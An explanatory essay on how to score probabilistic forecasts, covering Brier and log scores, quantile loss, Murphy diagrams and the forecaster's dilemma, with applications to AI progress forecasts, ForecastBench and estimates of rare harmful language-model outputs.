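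The split needs many forecasts in each group. If every stated probability is different, each group contains one question, and the observed frequency in that group is 0 or 1. The whole Brier score then appears as calibration error, however good the forecaster is. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping nearby probabilities into ranges, but Siegert notes that the parts then add up to the score the forecasts would get if each were replaced by the average for its range, which can differ from the original score.

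### Bias, information and noise

Calibration error can come from consistently leaning in one direction or from reacting to irrelevant news. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model that separates the two. Its example is two tosses of a fair coin, where the event is two heads and the true chance is 25%. The scores in this table are calculated from that example.

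| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | always 25% | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0 |

Suppose one forecaster sees the first toss of a coin and so has information. A second has the same information but is biased by a belief that the coin favours heads. A third has only noise to go on, and scores worse than someone who sees nothing. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score counts both the bias and the noise as calibration error.

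In the full model, an event happens if a hidden sum of signals is above zero, and each forecaster estimates that sum. Bias is the average estimate minus the average true sum. Information is the covariance between the estimate and the true sum, and noise is the variance in the estimates that remains after subtracting that covariance. Satopää and colleagues define all three on this unbounded scale because bias and noise are hard to separate on a scale that stops at 0% and 100%.

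They applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved, they estimate that noise accounts for about half of the Brier score, and bias and missing information for roughly a quarter each. Most groups overestimated the chance of change. The organisers designed the training in probability to reduce bias, but it improved scores almost entirely by reducing noise.

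Those proportions may not hold for forecasts about AI. The model assumes that questions are independent, and the tournament's questions, which ranged from bond yields to Ebola, nearly were. Satopää and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail for macroeconomic forecasts, where one process drives many outcomes. Scores on several AI benchmarks can also jump when one new AI system appears, so a misjudgment shared across questions could account for more of the error.

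### Two wrong forecasts of a 1% risk

Under both the Brier and log scores, forecasters who believe a risk is 1% can expect their best score from saying 1%. But the two scores can differ on which of two wrong forecasts is worse, such as 0.1% and 3% when the true chance is 1%.

| Expected score above the minimum | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.00008 | 0.0004 |
| Log score | 0.014 | 0.009 |

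The Brier score depends on the difference between forecast and truth, which is 0.9 percentage points for the low forecast and 2 percentage points for the high one. When probabilities are small, the log score depends mainly on the ratio between forecast and truth, and the low forecast is wrong by a factor of ten while the high one is wrong by a factor of three. Which mistake does more harm depends on the decision, and neither score measures that.

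Real results vary widely around these expected values. With 100 independent questions of this kind, the better score depends on how many of the events happen:

| Events that happen | Chance | Better Brier score | Better log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.1% forecast | 0.1% forecast |
| One | 37% | 0.1% forecast | 3% forecast |
| Two or more | 26% | 3% forecast | 3% forecast |

It takes far more than 100 questions to establish the difference in Brier scores. The low forecast gains 0.0009 on each question where the event doesn't happen and loses 0.057 on each question where it does. Its average gain is 0.00032 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.0058. The standard error over n questions is 0.0058/√n, so the average gain reaches two standard errors at about 1,300 questions. For the log score, it takes about 20,000 questions, because the difference depends almost entirely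 on the few events that happen.

Nobody will have 1,300 independent, resolved questions about AI catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term outcome.

Mistakes in resolving questions also matter more at low probabilities. If 1% of resolutions are wrong at random, an event with a true chance of 0.1% will be recorded as happening about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by forecasting about 1.1%, eleven times the true chance. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one set of questions that an automated search system resolved.

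Competition can lead forecasters to report lower probabilities than they believe. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier rounds of the tournament, became biased towards predicting no change in the last days before a question closed. They suspect that some reported 0.5% when they believed 5%, to improve their chance of winning. This worsens the expected Brier score by 0.002 per question. But if ten independent events each have a 5% chance, there is a 60% chance that none happens, in which case the lower forecasts score better than the honest ones.

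### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity and related short-term developments. It published the first accuracy results in September 2025, based on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

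Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
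| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Their log scores are 1.55 and 2.60. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 and 0.69. This comparison is harsh because it includes only events that happened, which makes anyone who gives higher probabilities look better. Still, four surprises in the same direction suggest that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

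The two groups' similar overall accuracy hides this difference. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Average accuracy over all topics is therefore little help in deciding which group to trust on AI.

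Short-term accuracy is little guide to whom to trust on long-term risk. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many unlikely events that did not occur and the many quantities that changed slowly. Such questions reward low probabilities and caution, and three years is a short time to test whether that caution was justified.

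### Errors that share a direction

Like RMSE, the Brier and log scores ignore whether a forecaster tends to be too high or too low. Suppose 20 events each have a 50% chance, and ten happen. One forecaster says 30% every time. Another says 70% for ten of the events and 30% for the other ten, and half the events in each group happen. Both have a Brier score of 0.29 and a log score of 0.78, and Murphy's split gives both a calibration error of 0.04 and no resolution. But the first forecaster expected six events and the second expected ten, so only the first would badly mislead anyone planning for the total number of incidents.

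The average error separates them, at −0.20 for the first forecaster and zero for the second. Reporting it next to the score costs nothing.

As with point forecasts, pooling reduces independent errors but not shared ones. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. In FRI's tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts.

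Shared causes also let a reckless forecaster win. Suppose 20 questions all depend on whether a laboratory releases a certain model, which has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler answers 90% to every question and scores either 0.01 or 0.81, an average of 0.41. The gambler has the worse expected score but wins half the time, and the same holds for the log score. A proper score rewards honesty in expectation, but a forecaster who only wants to come first isn't trying to get the best expected score. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess about a shared cause cannot decide the result.

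### Is 0.207 close to chance?

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Metaculus staff analysed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI after someone claimed that the site's forecasts on such questions were "near chance". The Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.207 on these questions and 0.237 on a smaller set that the claim partly relied on. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

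Metaculus also points out that a good score is sometimes unattainable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who assigns an event probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 for any probability between about 30% and 70%. So even an excellent forecaster can score close to 0.25 on hard questions.

Another of its arguments is weaker because calibration and resolution are separate. Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. It concludes that nobody can call the forecasts near chance if the data cannot rule out perfect calibration. But someone who forecasts the base rate for every question can be perfectly calibrated and still know nothing about which events will happen.

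The base rate is a harder baseline to beat than 50%. If 29% of the 64 questions resolved yes, always forecasting 29% would have earned a Brier score of 0.206, slightly better than the Community Prediction. If half resolved yes, always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.25. Nobody could have known the exact share in advance, but forecasters who expect most dramatic events not to happen can get close to it.

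The lead of 0.043 over a constant 50% is also subject to sampling error. If every forecast had been 29% or 71% and perfectly calibrated, the standard error over 64 independent questions would be about 0.024, which would make the lead 1.8 standard errors. Correlation between AI questions would probably make it less certain. So a score of 0.207 is reasonable evidence of some skill, but Metaculus goes too far when it calls a chance result "untenable".

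Metaculus has stronger evidence from 88 questions about numerical quantities, which it scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS averages the Brier scores of all questions of the form "will the value be below x?". The Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. A better baseline could shrink even this lead. Siegert found that measured resolution for forecasts of European summer temperatures fell by almost half when the reference changed from the long-run record to a forecast based on the previous summer.

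Metaculus's comparison of its two aggregates also depended on the choice between a Brier-type score (CRPS) and the log score. The Metaculus Prediction weights users by past performance and pushes the result towards the extremes. On numerical questions, it roughly matched the Community Prediction on CRPS but did worse on the log score. A Metaculus researcher attributes this mainly to the log score's heavier penalty for overconfidence.

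### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Average Brier scores give more weight to uncertain questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every 5% question perfectly but says 50% on the rest scores 0.125. Another says 5% on every 5% question but improves the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for a better average of about 0.099. The gap between them is smaller under the log score. If the second forecaster's improvement came from calibrated forecasts of about 18% and 82%, the log scores would be 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second.

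This makes raw scores a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different questions, a constant problem for ForecastBench, the AI forecasting benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced. Each round has 250 questions from prediction platforms and 250 that a program generates from datasets such as stock prices. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, while new AI models join in later rounds.

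Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the difficulty adjustment that ForecastBench adopted in 2025:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − difficulty of the question

For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together, using questions that more than one forecaster answered. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.05 on a question where the market scored 0.04, and another scores 0.20 where the market scored 0.24. The first has the better (lower) raw score, but the second has the better adjusted score, because subtracting the market's score gives +0.01 for the first and −0.04 for the second.

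In March 2026, FRI began to report results as a Brier Index. The benchmark adds the average difficulty back to the adjusted score, which gives a rescaled score B, and then calculates

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

On Epoch AI's description, 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is maximally wrong. Since √B is an RMSE for probabilities, an index of 75 corresponds to an RMSE of 25 percentage points. Within one category of questions, the conversion preserves the order of the forecasters but changes how large the gaps look. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives market-question scores from April 2026 of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. A gap of 4.5 points sounds small, but the AI system's Brier score was about 50% higher. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

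### What copying the market price would score

Entrants on the main leaderboard receive a recent market price with each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. An entrant can get a good score by copying a good forecast, without any forecasting skill.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying market prices. On 11 August 2026, the average difficulty of the market questions was 0.0769. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.3. The prices in the prompts were ten days older and slightly less accurate, so copying them would give an index of 70.9. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below 70.9.

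ForecastBench's own test models did better when they were given the market price. Their median index rose from 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%, to 68.1, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price unchanged.

In a stricter test against the market price on the due date, Dominus found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters and an AI system called Cassi came closest to beating the market significantly, with adjusted scores of −0.017 and −0.022 and uncorrected 95% intervals that exclude zero. Dominus considers the uncorrected results fair for these two because other people had already singled them out. That reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which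 FRI may have singled out partly because of luck, since it did so after Cassi had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

The analysis also shows that index values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed. It fell because the average difficulty of the resolved questions had risen by 37%, and the benchmark adds that average back before taking the square root. Their lead over the due-date price shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 index points for the same reason.

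Dominus recommends publishing the adjusted score with the level that copying would reach. Paleka and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2025 that benchmarks openly give AI systems the human forecasts and measure how much the systems improve on them.

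## How should a risk estimate be scored when underestimating costs more?

RMSE penalizes a forecast that is 10 points too low as much as one that is 10 points too high, but the two mistakes are rarely equally bad for someone preparing for a dangerous capability. A developer that underestimates how well its next model can hack may have its safeguards ready too late, while one that overestimates it pays for safeguards before it needs them. Several scores account for this difference. Some reward forecasters for reporting a higher number than they expect, and others only change how much each kind of mistake counts.

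### Quantile loss

Quantile loss charges one rate for each unit of underestimate and another for each unit of overestimate. For a forecast x and an outcome y,

loss = α(y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast

loss = (1 − α)(x − y) if the outcome is below it

If the penalty per unit is four times as large for underestimating as for overestimating, α is 0.8 and 1 − α is 0.2. Raising the forecast by one unit then reduces the penalty by 0.8 if the outcome is higher and adds 0.2 if it is lower. The expected penalty keeps falling until the chance of a higher outcome is down to 20%, so the best forecast to report is the 80th percentile.

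Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, which puts the 80th percentile at about 68.4. Reporting 68.4 instead of 60 raises the expected RMSE from 10 to 13.1 but lowers the expected quantile loss from 4.0 to 2.8. If the penalty grows with the square of the error and underestimates still count four times as much as overestimates, the best report is about 65.5. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this value an expectile.

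Which group did better on the 2025 benchmark forecasts depends on whether underestimates or overestimates count more. If underestimates count four times as much as overestimates, the average quantile loss is 7.0 for the AI Digest survey and 3.2 for Metaculus. If overestimates count four times as much, it is 3.1 for the survey and 6.1 for Metaculus. But both groups reported medians, so these figures don't show which is better at estimating an 80th percentile.

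A forecaster cannot do well on quantile loss just by reporting high numbers. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting the 90th percentile of wind speed at a wind farm two hours ahead, over 5,136 hours. Both methods' forecasts were above the actual wind speed close to the intended 90% of the time (89.7% for the first and 90.9% for the second). But the first method's forecasts were lower, averaging 9.2 metres per second compared with 9.7, and it had the better quantile scores.

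### When a precaution is worth its cost

For a yes-or-no event, unequal costs lead to a simple rule. Someone who wants to minimise expected costs should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the event times the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, the threshold is

p > C/L

A safeguard that costs $2 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the probability is above 2%.

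Suppose the true chance is 2.5%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0246 and 0.0244, which differ by less than 1%. But a developer who trusts the 1% forecast skips the safeguard and has an expected loss of $2.5 million, while one who trusts the 3% forecast pays $2 million for the safeguard. A third forecaster who says 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.0300, 23% worse than the second's, yet a developer who trusts the 10% forecast would also buy the safeguard.

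### Murphy diagrams

Many people with different costs may use the same forecast, and each of them has a different threshold. A Murphy diagram compares forecasts at every threshold from 0 to 1. For a threshold θ, each forecast gets the following score:

- θ if the forecast was above the threshold but the event did not happen
- 1 − θ if the forecast was at or below the threshold and the event happened
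- 0 otherwise

This is the user's regret, as a share of the loss L, compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance. Taking an unneeded precaution wastes its cost C, which equals θL. Failing to take a needed one loses L but saves C, so the net regret is (1 − θ)L. The diagram plots each forecaster's average score as a curve against θ.

In an invented example, a developer sells a system to 1,000 customers, and 30 of them will each have a serious incident that costs $100,000. Forecaster A can tell which half of the customers is fairly safe. A gives a 0.2% chance of an incident to 500 customers, one of whom has one, and 5.8% to the other 500, 29 of whom do. Forecaster B can spot a few very risky customers, and gives 30% to ten of them, three of whom have an incident, and 2.7% to the rest. Both are calibrated, and their Brier scores are almost equal (0.0283 for A and 0.0284 for B). The table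 shows the total cost of precautions and incidents if the developer follows each forecaster.

| Cost of precaution per customer | Threshold | Following A | Following B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
| $4,000 | 4% | $2.1 million | $2.7 million |
| $20,000 | 20% | $3.0 million | $2.9 million |

Forecaster A is more useful at thresholds between 0.2% and about 5.3%, and forecaster B is more useful from there up to 30%. Below 0.2% or above 30%, the developer treats every customer the same with either forecaster.

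If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for every user and under every proper scoring rule. This is uncommon. When Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters of 21 events, it was true of only three of the 45 pairs. They also compared economists' forecasts of US recessions with those of a model based on interest rates, over 186 quarters. The economists had the lower curve at every threshold, but the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds.

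The Brier score is twice the area under the curve, so it weights every threshold equally. Thresholds below 1% get only 1% of the total weight, although they are the ones that matter for cheap precautions against disasters. The log score weights each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% almost as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The two scores can therefore disagree about forecasts of small risks.

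### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that checking only how well forecasters did when disaster struck, as someone who cares mainly about disasters might, can make a good forecaster look worse than one who always predicts calamity. The paper's simulation used 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One third of the variance was predictable and the rest was luck.

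| Forecast | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| The predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The last forecast is deliberately far too high, but it has the lowest error on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes were high mostly because of unpredictable luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages 0.67, so even the best possible forecast looks much too low. The problem disappears when luck has little effect on outcomes.

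The same thing happens in ordinary business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether anyone predicted it. If the shop reviews its demand forecasts only for such days, it will find them too low even if they are calibrated.

Lerch and colleagues found similar distortions in real forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. When they scored four models only on quarters with unusually high inflation, all four seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter. That is implausible because forecasters know more about the current quarter than about the next year.

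The four AI results from the 2022 existential-risk tournament have the same problem, because all four events happened. Someone who gave 99% to every dramatic AI event would have had a Brier score of 0.0001 on them. To test whether the superforecasters gave AI progress too little probability, we would also need the AI questions where nothing dramatic happened. We can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, for example by checking how often events happened when a forecaster gave them less than a 10% chance.

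### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Evaluators can emphasise extremes without creating this incentive if forecasters give a full probability distribution. The CRPS gives equal weight to every question of the form "will the value be at most z?", and a threshold-weighted version gives some of them more:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. An evaluator interested only in values above 80 can set w(z) to 1 above 80 and 0 below. Because the weight depends on z and not on y, the score still penalizes a forecaster who predicts an extreme that doesn't occur. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the correct order, with 0.018 for the best forecast, 0.019 for the one that ignores the predictable part and 0.575 for the exaggerated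 one.

The gap between 0.018 and 0.019 is small, and weighting generally did little to help Lerch and colleagues tell good forecasts from bad ones. When one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that a test based on the ordinary log score is close to the most powerful test possible.

A more serious problem arises when no outcome reaches the range of interest. The weighted score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster put there, and whoever put the least there gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues ran tests with 100 outcomes whose upper extremes were more common than a normal distribution allows. They compared a normal forecast with a better one that partly allowed for those extremes. As they raised the threshold, the weighted tests favored the normal forecast more often. If an evaluator applied such a score to AI disasters after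 a few years without one, the best score would go to whoever had given them the lowest probability.

Weighted scores of this kind also require the forecast to be a probability distribution. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to make scores for single-number forecasts emphasise extremes without the same distortion.

### Scoring estimates of rare AI behaviour

Evaluators can measure some AI risks directly by estimating how often a model produces a harmful output, but this is difficult when the probability is tiny. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, a plain sample of 500 contains none 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples. The method draws answers from altered, less safe versions of the model and corrects for the alteration.

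*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimation methods on a problem where the true answer is known. Wu and Hilton asked how often random input would make a language model output a particular token (a word or part of a word). Their models had one to four layers, which is very small by current standards. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They limited the estimation methods to about 65,000 runs of each model.

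Squared error would be a poor score here, because the most common tokens would dominate it. If the truth is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the squared error is close to zero although the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Wu and Hilton chose Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability π to the estimate p:

loss = π/p − ln(π/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and some of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody could make this adjustment for a real risk, because its true probability is unknown.

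Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses that avoids the adjustment. Like a Murphy diagram, it works with thresholds. The loss adds up the distance from the truth at every threshold t between the estimate and the truth, weighted by

1/(t + ε)^α

A higher α gives more weight to low thresholds, which penalises underestimates more. This α is not the one in quantile loss. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With ε at zero, the family includes squared error (α = 0) and Itakura-Saito loss (α = 2). At α = 1.5, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor give the same loss.

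The table gives the penalty for an estimate ten times too low divided by the penalty for one ten times too high, when the true probability is very small.

| Loss | Too low / too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | tiny penalty |
| Log score | 0.2 | infinite penalty |
| Error in the logarithm | 1 | infinite penalty |
| Parulekar and Liu, α = 1.5 | about 1 | large but finite |
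| Itakura-Saito | 4.8 | infinite penalty |

For an error of a given factor, the log score penalises overestimates about five times as heavily as underestimates. It is known for penalising forecasters who dismiss rare events, and that penalty does grow without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

The choice of loss changed which method did better. Parulekar and Liu compared their method with Wu and Hilton's, which tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. With squared error in the logarithm, the new method did better on all three models. With α = 1.5, it did better on two and tied on the third. With Itakura-Saito loss, the method that overestimates did better. The true probabilities are also uncertain, because they are estimated from samples. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%.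 Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody has tested whether these results hold for models of modern size.

The reversal occurs because noisy estimates score better under squared error when scaled down, as in wave modelling, but better under Itakura-Saito loss when scaled up. For example, suppose a method is equally likely to be too low or too high, and its errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 3. Dividing all its estimates by about 6 minimises the expected squared error, while multiplying them by about 1.8 minimises the expected Itakura-Saito loss.

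### Reporting the direction of errors separately

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a symmetric error in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and report its direction separately. They wanted to predict from a small test how a model would behave once people used it far more. For each prompt, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous substance. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

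The method fits a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts and extends it, using a scale on which theory suggests that extremes follow a line. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

| | Line through the extremes | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error, powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The average errors correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. Jones and colleagues report the share of underestimates because an underestimate gives developers "a false sense of security".

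The share of estimates that are too low is easy to understand, but it ignores how far too low they are, and a method that always answered 100% would score perfectly. The average error can also hide a few very large misses. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

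An underestimate can also matter more for some questions than for others. Jones and colleagues next predicted what share of prompts would produce the harmful content with a probability above a set level. Here the average error was about 0.8 powers of ten for the line and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the bell curve. They explain that moderate underestimates of the extremes led to very large underestimates of how common dangerous prompts are.

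No loss function can correct for testing on the wrong prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in the test resemble those in real use, and they note that attackers may adapt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve language models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts. An estimate that is accurate for ordinary prompts can be far too low for prompts designed to cause harm.

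### Does a deliberately high estimate mix evidence with values?

A forecaster who expects 60 but reports 68.4 has combined a prediction with a judgement that underestimating is worse than overestimating. A reader who sees only the 68.4 can't separate the two. If overestimating is worse for that reader, they need a number below 60 and can't work it out.

Safety margins can also add up without anyone noticing. Suppose the forecaster adds 8.4 points for caution, an evaluator who mistakes the result for a best guess adds another 8.4, and a manager does the same. The final figure is about 85, which the original forecaster thinks has a 99.4% chance of being too high.

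Forecasters can avoid both problems by reporting a full distribution, or at least several percentiles, and leaving the costs to the decision-maker. The developer can then use the 80th percentile, and someone with the opposite costs can use the 20th. This works well when people with different costs use the same forecast, or when their costs are confidential. Ehm and colleagues list confidentiality among the reasons forecasters often don't know how their numbers will be used.

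According to Ehm and colleagues, the economist Andrew Patton takes the opposing view that whoever requests a forecast should announce the exact loss function. They call this "a very valid point", especially when forecasters are paid for their results. Announcing it also has a practical advantage, because a forecaster who thinks hard about the 80th percentile alone may estimate it better than one who reads it off a hastily drawn distribution. But the number should then be labelled "80th percentile" so that nobody mistakes it for a best guess.

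The objection does not apply to every asymmetric loss. Itakura-Saito loss is proper, so a forecaster who is unsure of a probability does best by reporting its expected value. Suppose a behaviour's true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The expected value is about 1 in 20,000, which is the best report under either Itakura-Saito loss or squared error. Squared error in the logarithm gives a tenfold overestimate the same penalty as a tenfold underestimate, but the best report under it is 1 in 100,000, five times lower. A forecaster scored this way can therefore do better by understating a risk.

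### Forecasts of extinction

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the usual way, because no one would be left to calculate the score if extinction happened. People can score such forecasts only when extinction doesn't happen, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. The lowest forecast then gets the best score, whether or not it was reasonable.

Survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better, and most of today's forecasters will not live to see it. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and another at 10%. They are giving survival probabilities of 99.9% and 90%, so survival would favour the first forecast by a factor of only 1.11.

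Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, such as the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament. Accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to participants' estimates of long-term risk, so even a clear winner would not have helped us decide whether to believe the high estimates or the low ones.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This score is available within weeks and may encourage people to take opposing arguments seriously. But if the whole group shares a mistake, a forecaster gets the best score by predicting that mistake.

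Estimates of rare AI behaviour are another substitute. Evaluators can check these estimates against measurements, but the estimates cover only one step towards a catastrophe. A forecaster could predict perfectly how often a model gives dangerous instructions and still be badly wrong about how often someone would succeed in using them.

The cost-loss rule at least shows when the disagreement matters. A precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth up to one ten-thousandth of the loss from extinction to the person who puts the risk at 0.1%, and up to one hundredth to the person who puts it at 10%. If they agree on the size of the loss, both should support the precaution if it costs less than the lower figure and reject it if it costs more than the higher one. They need to settle whose forecast is better only if the cost falls in between.
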